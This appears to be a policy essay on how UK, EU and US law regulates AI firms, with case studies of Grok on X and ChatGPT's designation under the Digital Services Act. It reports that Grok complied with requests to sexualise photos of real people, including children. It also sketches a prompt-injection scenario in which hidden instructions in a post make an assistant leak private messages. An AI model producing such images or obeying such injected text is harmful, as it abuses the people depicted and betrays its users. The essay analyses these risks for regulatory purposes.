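Borio and colleagues' test needs adapting for AI because the relevant laws do not regulate balance sheets. One can instead ask whether a duty depends on a single service or model, or on how a company operates and combines several of them. The answer often differs between the condition that triggers a law and the duties that follow.

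| Rule | What triggers it | What the duties depend on | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act duties | A service offers sharing between users, search or pornography | That service | Activity-based |
| Digital Services Act duties for very large services | One service reaches 45 million monthly EU users and the Commission designates it | That service and its related systems | Activity-based and stricter for large services, with some entity-based features |
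| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | A company puts such a model on the EU market | That model | Activity-based |
| California's SB 53 | A company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; some duties also need revenue above $500 million | The model and the company's wider safety practices | Mixed trigger, largely entity-based duties |

Under the Online Safety Act, Tansy has one set of duties for search and another for sharing. Both are activity-based rules, since neither limits how Tansy's maker may combine the two functions. The Act's risk assessment goes slightly further, because a social network may have to consider its own chatbot in it.

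When the Digital Services Act was still a proposal, Restoy called its provisions for big technology firms entity-based, pointing to its requirements on governance, risk management and audit. However, the Act's threshold of 45 million users applies to each service separately. If a company owns a designated social network and a small chat app, the network's designation does not extend to the app. In this respect the Act resembles the stricter rule for large payment providers.

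Its entity-based side comes from the duty to assess systems connected to the designated service. A network must therefore consider its chatbot alongside its recommendation algorithm, and can look at how they affect each other. The duty covers only combinations around one service, rather than the whole company. If the company moved the chatbot into a separate app, the assessment could stop covering it, unless the app remained connected to the network or reached the threshold on its own.

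Under the AI Act, a company with three general-purpose models must meet the duties for each one separately, and models that pose "systemic risk" carry extra duties. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that the Commission can amend the thresholds as technology improves.

The duties depend on the model or system, but the regulator that supervises them depends on the firm. That is why the trip planner built on Tansy's model changed regulators when its owner did.

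California's SB 53, passed in 2025, combines rules for activities with rules for firms. It covers companies that train a sufficiently large model. A covered company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, its security and the risks from its own use of its models, so these duties extend beyond any single product.

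SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An entity-based law can therefore cover much of a company's conduct while requiring little of the company.

### Regulating frontier AI developers as firms

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for entity-based AI rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose that rules on the most advanced AI should apply to the companies developing it, rather than being triggered by a model's properties or by what people use it for.

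Many proposals use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as the trigger for regulation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that compute is fairly easy to measure and correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that a compute threshold exempts small developers.

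In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It performed better when given more computing power to work out each answer, which does not count as training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on ever larger initial training runs would be undermined if companies found other ways to improve models.

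Measuring compute is also becoming harder. Regulators would need to decide whether to count the compute used for failed training runs, for generating artificial training data, and for learning that continues after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that narrow counting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work.

A law could instead apply once a model showed a dangerous ability, such as skill at deceiving its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities.

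Rules triggered by how a business uses AI can be too broad. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI in decisions that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined decisions so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Use-based rules also come too late for some risks. If training has made a model deceptive, the business using it usually can't detect the problem.

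Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so this year. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute. They could also combine the approaches by applying company-wide duties to anyone who has trained a model above a compute threshold, which is close to what SB 53 later did.

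American law regulates medicines largely one product at a time, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products, however, can become riskier overnight if the bank's own processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think advanced AI is more like banking than medicine, because a developer can change a model after release and a widely used system constantly faces new attacks.

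Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. One might be good at acting independently but know little about biological weapons, while a weaker model has that knowledge.

Company-wide duties also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models and combine them with other software. A law could require a developer to report the dangerous abilities it has found, and what it has done about them, at regular intervals and before any major change, rather than with each "new" release. The proposal leaves open how demanding the law should be, with options ranging from disclosure, to compulsory risk officers and outside auditors, to continuous inspection of the kind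 nuclear plants face.

One objection is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that regulators would easily spot this among the few firms at the frontier.

Accounting within one company could cause more trouble. Like compute, spending is hard to measure when a large technology firm uses the same data centres and engineers for its chatbot and its advertising, because the firm would have to decide how much of their cost is AI research. The choice of method matters most for firms near the threshold, since a developer spending $10 billion would remain covered under almost any reasonable method.

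A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for the many risks behind the frontier. But they think the rules would still be necessary, because the largest developers would keep facing new risks first.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, argues more broadly that AI consists of layers that respond differently to intervention, and that treating it as one object of regulation can make any risk seem to justify sweeping oversight.

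The proposal would solve only part of the problem Tansy poses. If Tansy's maker spent enough, it would keep its company-wide duties through every merger, whether it added search, joined the network or sold access to the model. But the savings firm, the travel company and the network that licenses Tansy would be outside the rules unless they did expensive AI research of their own. The duties would also be aimed at dangers such as large cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer them as a way to protect a teenager from a harmful conversation, so services would still need rules for that.

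### Is an AI company like a bank?

Entity-based rules make sense for banks because deposits and long-term loans are riskier together than apart. A technology company may combine a capable model, detailed user data and a service that reaches hundreds of millions of people. The same reasoning would apply to that company only if the combination created a risk that none of the three creates alone.

Combining capabilities in one AI assistant can create security risks. An assistant that reads public posts may encounter one containing hidden instructions from an attacker. If it can also read a user's private messages and send messages, the attacker might trick it into passing on their contents. The assistant would have nothing to leak without access to private data, and leaking that data would be much harder if it couldn't send anything. When one company offers the same assistant to hundreds of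 millions of people, a single weakness exposes all of them.

An AI developer could fail in a way that resembles a bank failure. Borio and colleagues define a firm's failure to include disruption to its operations as well as insolvency. If thousands of businesses run on one developer's model, a fault in that model could interrupt all of them at once, even if the developer is solvent.

The comparison is weak in other ways, because leverage has a simple measure. A bank that funds £100 of loans with £95 of borrowed money and £5 of capital is insolvent after losing 6% of its loans, whereas one with £10 of capital would survive. Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring more capital. No equivalent ratio exists for the combination of a model, user data and reach, and it is unclear how much less data or how many fewer users would make it safe.

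A chatbot also causes harm differently from a bank, because it can mislead or manipulate people while its owner is highly profitable. Ehrentraud and colleagues acknowledge that most of the risks from big technology firms have little to do with their financial soundness, so capital and liquidity requirements may not be effective against them. They favour duties on governance, conduct and resilience. The banking analogy therefore supports looking at the whole firm, but not copying the tools of bank regulation.

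Many of the risks of combining AI capabilities also arise within one product. An assistant can leak private messages only if it can both read and send them, and a rule for assistants could limit either ability, whoever owns the product. A company-wide rule adds more when the risk crosses products, such as when a chatbot in one app uses data from another or one faulty model runs in several services.

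Finally, companies can create the same combination by contract. If the social network licenses Tansy instead of buying its maker, one company has the model and the other has the data and the users. A rule for firms that hold all three would cover neither company. Banks did something similar with off-balance-sheet vehicles. Legal tests that treat companies under common ownership as one would not help, because the network and Tansy's maker have different owners.

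Ehrentraud and colleagues addressed a related problem with cloud computing, which banks often buy from outside companies. They recommended separate rules for any supplier of critical technology to financial institutions, whether or not it belongs to a big technology group. A similar rule for AI could place duties on developers whose models many other services depend on, even if those developers have few users of their own.

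## A chatbot inside a social network: Grok and X

In the Tansy example, a social network licensed its chatbot from another company. X, formerly Twitter, got its chatbot, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned X when the scandal over Grok broke in January 2026. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X had deployed Grok since 2024 to let users generate text and images and to add context to their posts. xAI also offered Grok as a standalone chatbot with its own app and website. People could therefore use Grok in a service that owed the Online Safety Act's full duties on illegal content, or in another that owed almost none.

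### How people made the images

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone can tag it in a reply to someone else's post with a request, and it answers in the same thread. In late December 2025, people began using a new feature to alter photographs this way, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the broadcaster DW. They no longer needed special software to make a stranger appear undressed, only a posted photograph and a one-line request.

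*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image.

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok made that week for about 8,500 people. Around 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. A manual check of these found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young children. Most of the other examples involved teenagers who had posted their own pictures with a harmless request. Male users then asked for sexualised versions, and Grok complied in every example that Bouchaud lists.

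Grok's account posted far more images after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the next nine days, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to identify sexualised images of women and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, made a separate estimate from a random sample.

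| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million in total |

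The estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions. The reporters counted only women and called their figure conservative, while CCDH counted everyone and treated swimwear as sexual. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case. The newspaper's separate count makes it harder to attribute the result to CCDH's dispute with Musk.

CCDH's figure for children is less precise because it found only 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. That scales up to more than 23,000 across the 4.6 million images that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as CCDH's total, but chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. None of these figures is a count of offences. Ofcom says only that such images "may amount to criminal offences".

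Even the lowest estimate is very large. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work to make than a picture, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the forum had no built-in audience, while Grok's pictures appeared under the posts of the people they showed.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). But a week later Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the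 internet, had also found that people were using the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

The company had therefore acted most firmly in the product with the heavier legal duties. In finance, a change made only where the duty applied was one sign of arbitrage. Publicity explains the change here at least as well, because the pictures on X were visible to everyone, unlike those in the app.

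### Applying the UK test to Grok

Ofcom had set out its test for chatbots on 18 December 2025, about a week before the images began to spread. A chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot that misses any one of these is inside the Act, but only for the duties that go with that condition.

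For Grok on X, the answer comes at once, because X is a user-to-user service and the chatbot is part of it.

A person who altered a photograph in the standalone Grok app and kept the result had shared nothing with another user, so Ofcom could not regulate the image under the sharing condition. Web search in the app would not have brought the image under the search duties either, because a picture that a chatbot makes without searching is not search content.

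The standalone Grok service still falls under the Act because its terms of service explicitly allow users to generate pornography, as Rei-Anderson notes. But the only duty that follows is to use highly effective age checks. By January 2026, Ofcom had already fined another AI service, a site that undresses people in photographs, for lacking robust age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

On 3 February Ofcom announced that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks. Age checks keep children away from pornography but do not protect a woman whose adult colleague has altered her photograph.

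Common ownership made no difference, because the Act attaches its duties to services. An entity-based rule that covered xAI's whole group would have applied to both versions of Grok.

The gap concerns companies' duties. People who made the images could still be breaking the criminal law. In Britain it is an offence to possess sexual images of children, real or artificial, and to share an intimate image of anyone without consent. On 6 February 2026 it also became an offence to create or request such an image of an adult without consent. Police can pursue individuals under these laws, but the laws do not require xAI to design Grok to refuse such requests.

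### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Much of the case concerns what X did before the images appeared. The Act requires a provider to update its risk assessment before it significantly changes its service. Adding an image editor to public threads looks like such a change, so Ofcom can ask what X had written about the risks beforehand.

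X must also use proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the worst illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate image abuse, and must remove it swiftly once it knows about it. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and pictures from deleted posts still opened through their direct links. This suggests that X may have breached its removal duty, though a breach also depends on when X learned of each image.

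Ofcom also gathered its own evidence. In February it announced a behavioural audit in which its researchers would test X and the version of Grok on it, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), named after the company that provides X in Britain, gives the reasons. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, but the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it.

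The case was still open and had not reached a provisional decision. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

By October, X had changed its age checks and its chatbot without any finding against it. Ofcom's questions seem to have led directly to the change in age checks. The changes to Grok are harder to credit to one regulator, since authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States had also begun investigations. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still generated sexualised images on request after those changes, even when users said that the subjects had not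 consented.

### The gap inside a covered service

As with Tansy's answers, a picture that Grok makes in a private chat on X is outside the illegal content duties until a user posts it.

| What a user does | Do the illegal content duties apply to the image? |
|---|---|
| Makes it in the Grok app and keeps it | No |
| Makes it in a private chat with Grok on X and keeps it | No |
| Makes it in the Grok app and posts it on X | Yes, for X, once it is posted |
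| Tags Grok in a public thread, where Grok's account posts it | Probably, for X, but lawyers could dispute it |

Whether Grok is part of X makes no difference for a private image. A law that only added standalone chatbots to the list of covered services would not change the answer in the first two rows.

The last row matters most for Ofcom's case because it covers the pictures that caused the scandal, which were posted by the account of X's own chatbot. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, would not count such pictures as user-generated content, because it treats all of a provider's own accounts alike, whether software or staff run them. Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives this reading some support. Its rules on who counts as the provider of certain services say that a person who makes an automated tool available on a service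 controls whatever the tool generates. By analogy, X controls Grok's pictures, and the duties would start only when a user reposted one.

A good argument on the other side starts from section 55, which treats content that a user generates with an automated tool as the user's own. Winston Taylor reads this as depending on who applied the tool, regardless of who controls it. Someone who tags Grok and types an instruction has arguably applied it, much as they might apply a photo filter. Ofcom's description of the Grok account as "being used to create and share" the images fits this reading.

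Treating the picture as the user's content also makes it easier to show that the picture is illegal. A provider only has to act on content that it can reasonably infer amounts to an offence, and most offences require a state of mind. Winston Taylor points out that the Act leaves open whether a chatbot can have one. With the Grok images, the provider could consider the state of mind of the person who asked for the picture, whose request was usually in the thread. Illegality would be harder to show if a chatbot produced the material unprompted.

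### Would a wider perimeter help?

If the Act is built to limit the spread of content, as Rei-Anderson argues, a wider perimeter may help little with a photograph that someone alters privately in the Grok app. Three of the Act's duties fit that case badly:

- The risk assessment is partly about how content may spread, but this image has not spread.
- The duty to remove illegal content quickly comes too late, since the person who asked for the image already has it.
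- Reporting tools depend on someone seeing the image and objecting. The woman in the photograph may not use Grok and may never learn that the picture exists.

One duty fits chatbots much better because it does not depend on content spreading. Providers must manage the risk that people will use the service to commit the Act's priority offences. If those include making an intimate image without consent, a chatbot provider would have to make that harder, most obviously by having the model refuse. So Rei-Anderson's argument holds for most of the Act's duties but probably not for all.

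The definition of illegal content would also need to change. It currently covers only user-generated content on a user-to-user service, so chatbots could be added to the list of covered services without any duty applying to the text and images they generate in private.

Rei-Anderson also warns that widening the Act could do damage. A site such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, might have to assess the risks of each one, and chatbot companies might start monitoring private conversations to show that they comply. The strength of this objection depends on the duty imposed. A duty to find illegal conversations would encourage surveillance, but a model can refuse to undress someone in an image without anybody reading the chat.

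The government argues that similar risks should carry similar duties. Even before the scandal, ministers had told Parliament that they would look at how to regulate chatbots. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that in January Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, acknowledged that the Act did not cover all chatbots. The December consultation starts from the same problem.

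Grok is a good example of this, since the app and the account on X could make the same picture. But the principle leaves open which duties the two should share. If ministers copied the social network's duties across, Grok's app would have to provide reporting tools and meet removal targets for pictures that only the user sees. Parliament has given ministers a power to amend the Act for AI services, and they could instead use it to write duties about what a chatbot will make.

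### The EU's duty to assess risks

X is also a very large online platform (VLOP) in the EU. Article 34 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the provider to assess systemic risks from the design and operation of the service and its "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and from how people use the service. This main duty covers the risks of the designated service as a whole, so regulators do not need to ask whether Grok passes a test for chatbots.

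The duty is broader than Ofcom's in that it covers negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, private life, data protection and the rights of the child, whether or not a user has posted anything. If enough people used a private chat on X to digitally undress classmates in photos, the harm could be a systemic risk even if the pictures never appeared in a thread. The provider must still decide whether the risk is large enough to be systemic, and the Act sets no numerical threshold.

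A VLOP must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and also before it launches any function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The second requirement is more useful for products that merge, because it applies to an existing chatbot when a network plans to build it in, before the public has used the combination. It also requires the provider to decide in advance whether its own new feature is likely to have a critical impact.

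On 26 January 2026 the European Commission announced formal proceedings against X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. It is also examining whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report on Grok's functions before launching them.

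Image editing gives the Commission a strong case on that second point because the risk was foreseeable. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, and X was offering something similar on a network where users could reach strangers' photographs with a single reply. But the duty depends on whether a feature was likely to have a critical impact when it launched. X could argue that the surge after Musk's post was exceptional, and that Grok had posted images for a long time without a similar surge.

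Grok also affects which posts people see on X. In January, the Commission extended an earlier case against the company, opened in December 2023, to cover the recommender system that chooses those posts. The extension includes X's switch to a system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Article 34 names algorithmic systems, so it would be hard to argue that this use of Grok is outside the assessment.

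### What X's risk reports left out

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced under the Act mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. A report written before X deployed Grok widely could not have covered it, so the omission is most serious in the later reports.

X could have had a legal reason for the omission if Grok were a separate product. Vergnolle therefore studied the legal and technical links between the two and found that the company offers Grok in three variants. In Vergnolle's analysis, each variant is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed all three.

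The argument is easy to accept for the account that posts in X's threads, because its pictures appear on X, X's users request them, and X can switch the function off, as it did in January. The question is more open for the standalone app. People can post its images to X, but they can do that with images from any generator, so calling the app a related system would need a closer connection, such as shared accounts, shared data or a button that posts to X. Common ownership alone looks like a weak basis, because Article 34 also requires the assessment to be specific to the provider's services.

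The Commission's announcement concerns only Grok's functions within X. It does not settle whether the separate Grok app is a related system, and the app is unlikely to have its own designation. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in late 2025, and more than half of them would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the Act's threshold of 45 million. So the EU may have a division much like Britain's, in which the regulator can examine Grok's functions within X but has less power over the separate app.

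X's reports also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and children's access to X, which leaves out children who appear in other people's images. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". X had some freedom to make that judgment because providers write their own assessments. Vergnolle argues that providers should not also be free to decide which integrated products to leave out, and wants the Commission to define what counts as a related system.

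According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, which suggests that the risk received little attention. A proper assessment might have exposed the problem, but the company could also have met the duty with another paragraph saying the risk was managed. Britain's Online Safety Act has the same weakness, since it also relies on providers to assess themselves first.

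By early December 2026 the Commission had not decided the Grok case. While its proceedings are open, regulators in the member states cannot enforce the Act against X over the same suspected breaches, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. The Commission's earlier case against X took nearly two years to result in a fine, €120 million for transparency breaches in December 2025, whereas Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days.

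## Search added to a chatbot and AI answers added to search

X added a chatbot to a social network that the European Commission had already placed in the top tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a standalone chatbot in November 2022 and added web search in October 2024. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), which put it in the same tier. Google did the reverse, adding AI-written answers to a search engine that had been a VLOSE since 2023.

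### How the Digital Services Act sorts services

The DSA applies only to "intermediary services", which carry or store information that their users provide. The text that the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament agreed in 2022 lists three kinds:

- A mere conduit transmits users' information or connects them to a network, as a virtual private network does.
- A caching service keeps temporary copies so that information reaches other users more efficiently, as a content delivery network does.
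- A hosting service stores information that a user provides and asks it to store, as cloud storage does.

An online platform is a hosting service that also makes information its users provide available to the public, as a social network does. Private messaging doesn't count, because the sender picks a limited number of recipients. A public feature also doesn't count if it is a minor part of another product and cannot work without that product, unless the company built it in to get around the Act. The drafters evidently considered that companies might merge products to escape the platform rules.

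Duties increase with each category. Every intermediary must publish its terms and a point of contact. Hosting services must also let people report illegal content, and online platforms have further duties, for example on advertising.

The Act also protects intermediaries from liability for what their users do. A hosting service is not liable for illegal material that a user stored there if it does not know about the material and removes it quickly after learning of it. This protection does not cover information that the provider produces itself.

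Search engines fit awkwardly into this scheme, because the Act calls them intermediary services but does not list them under any of the three types. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that they are hosting services, since they store users' queries to improve and personalise results. An earlier Council draft gave search engines their own category, but the final Act did not.

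Article 3(j) sets the scope test for a search engine, which has four parts:

- It is an intermediary service.
- People can enter a query on any subject, in any form.
- The query searches, in principle, all websites, or all those in one language.
- The results can come in any format in which related information can be found.

A search box on a shop's website does not meet the third part. The fourth part does not require a list of links, even though legislators wrote it before ChatGPT existed.

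### How ChatGPT came to be designated

OpenAI has had to publish user figures for ChatGPT search because every search engine in the EU must do so at least every six months. The figures exclude people who use ChatGPT without search.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
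| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The 45 million threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. ChatGPT search was just below it in March 2025 and had reached more than four times the threshold by September 2026.

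The Commission's decision came about ten months after OpenAI first disclosed a user figure above the threshold, much longer than it takes to compare the two numbers. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that in February 2026 the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment by the end of March. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still working on the question in late April, when OpenAI published the figure of 159.1 million.

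The Commission, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to people's prompts and queries, including by searching the web. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, described this as the first such classification for an AI chatbot.

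The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* puts that at January 2027. Until then ChatGPT owes the general duties of a search engine, which both OpenAI and the Commission have treated as applying since 2024. From January OpenAI must also:

- assess and reduce the systemic risks of the service;
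- commission an independent audit every year and set up a separate compliance team;
- publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows in the EU, where it began selling them in August 2026;
- give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks;
- pay a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A VLOSE that uses a recommender system must also offer a version not based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to infer what someone wants. This duty is hard to apply to a chatbot. ChatGPT can adapt its answers to a person's earlier conversations, but the Act has no specific provision on whether that makes it a recommender system. If it is one, OpenAI might have to offer a version of ChatGPT without this personalization.

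### The case for calling a chatbot a search engine

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that when ChatGPT searches the web, it provides the same service as a traditional search engine in a different format. In this mode, it accepts a question on any subject, collects information from websites and returns a summary with links.

Some websites block OpenAI's crawler, but the words "in principle" in Article 3(j) allow for gaps. Even Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. OpenAI also relies partly on other companies' search engines, which led Taylor Wessing to doubt whether similar chatbots are search services under British law. There is less reason for that doubt under EU law, because Article 3(j) depends on what a service lets users do and does not mention who runs the index.

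Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the Act's purpose. The DSA is meant to control risks to public debate and fundamental rights, and a service that answers questions for 120 million people creates those risks whether it shows links or paragraphs. The Commission also put substance over form in its December 2025 decision against X, when it determined which company counted as the provider.

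Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT could be a search engine even when it does not search. They reason that training compresses much of the web into a model's parameters, and that recalling a fact from them serves the same need as looking it up in an index. This is the weakest part of their case, because Article 3(j) requires a search of websites and a model that answers from its parameters consults none. The Act also counts only users who saw information "indexed and presented" by the search engine. If serving the same need were enough, a large digital encyclopaedia might qualify as a search engine too.

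The argument would still matter for chatbots smaller than ChatGPT. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 30 million trigger a web search. It would fall below the threshold under OpenAI's way of counting, but Lorente and Gardhouse would count all 60 million because the chatbot decides for itself when to search.

The law on counting users is unsettled. The Commission has never used its power to set a binding method, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the supervision fees of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the user-counting method behind them should have been set in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. A week earlier, the court had upheld the designation of the online retailer Zalando. PPC Land reports that the court accepted a count of more than 83 million users, although Zalando argued that only 30 million used the part of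 its site where other companies sell goods. The Zalando ruling helps the Commission in disputes over services that only partly fit a category.

### Is ChatGPT an intermediary at all?

The first part of the test causes more difficulty than the word "search". The legal scholar Marco Bassini points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Act is based on the assumption that intermediaries are broadly neutral about information that comes from others. Unlike a search engine, which lists other people's pages, ChatGPT writes its own text, so it may have crossed from compiling material into something closer to editing.

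Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a related argument, made by three scholars in 2023, that a chatbot does not host what its users provide, because users ask for information but the model produces the text. The EU's highest court had already held, in a case about eBay, that a host can lose its protection from liability if it gives up its neutral position.

Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the critics look at the wrong information. ChatGPT stores users' prompts, which people expect to find again in their conversation history. It also stores custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for others. Storing this material could make ChatGPT an intermediary even if it does not host its answers.

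The reply answers the objection for custom GPTs, which users clearly ask OpenAI to store. It is less convincing for prompts, because almost any online service that stores what people type would then be a host. Recital 119 of the AI Act, under which a chatbot with web search can be a search engine, helps the Commission more. But it belongs to a different law, passed two years after the DSA, and a court might give it little weight. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in court, and OpenAI could make the neutrality argument if it did the same.

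### Which conversations does the designation cover?

The Commission announced the designation without publishing the full text of its decision. The Next Web noted in *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, written that week, that it had not seen the text, and experts told Politico that without it they could not say exactly what OpenAI must do. Claims about the decision's reach therefore rest largely on the announcement and earlier cases.

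The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the example of someone asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. The DSA should now cover the answer, but it may not cover a follow-up conversation about whom to vote for, even though misinformation could come up there too. ChatGPT is likely to search the web for the candidates' names because it needs current facts. It could discuss whom to vote for using only its parameters and what the person has already told it.

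This line would be hard to apply. The person sees one conversation, and ChatGPT decides at each turn whether to search. Its advice on how to vote may also draw on a page about a candidate's policies that it found two messages earlier. A regulator would have to decide whether that advice was still a search result. If someone asked both questions in one message, part of the answer would be covered and the status of the rest would be doubtful.

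The evidence is mixed on how broadly the Commission will read its own decision. It counted the users of ChatGPT search to reach the threshold, which suggests a narrow scope, but it designated "ChatGPT" without qualification. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the Commission has treated other mixed services the same way. For example, it designated Snapchat for its social network and did not include its private messaging. OpenAI's duties could therefore be narrower than the name "ChatGPT" implies.

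One way Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest to extend regulation to the rest of ChatGPT is to treat the chat function as a related system, which could bring it into the kind of risk assessment that X faced over Grok. Chat and search are much more closely connected than X and the separate Grok app, because the same model holds the conversation, decides when to search and writes up the results, all in one window. OpenAI would find it hard to assess the search feature without examining the model.

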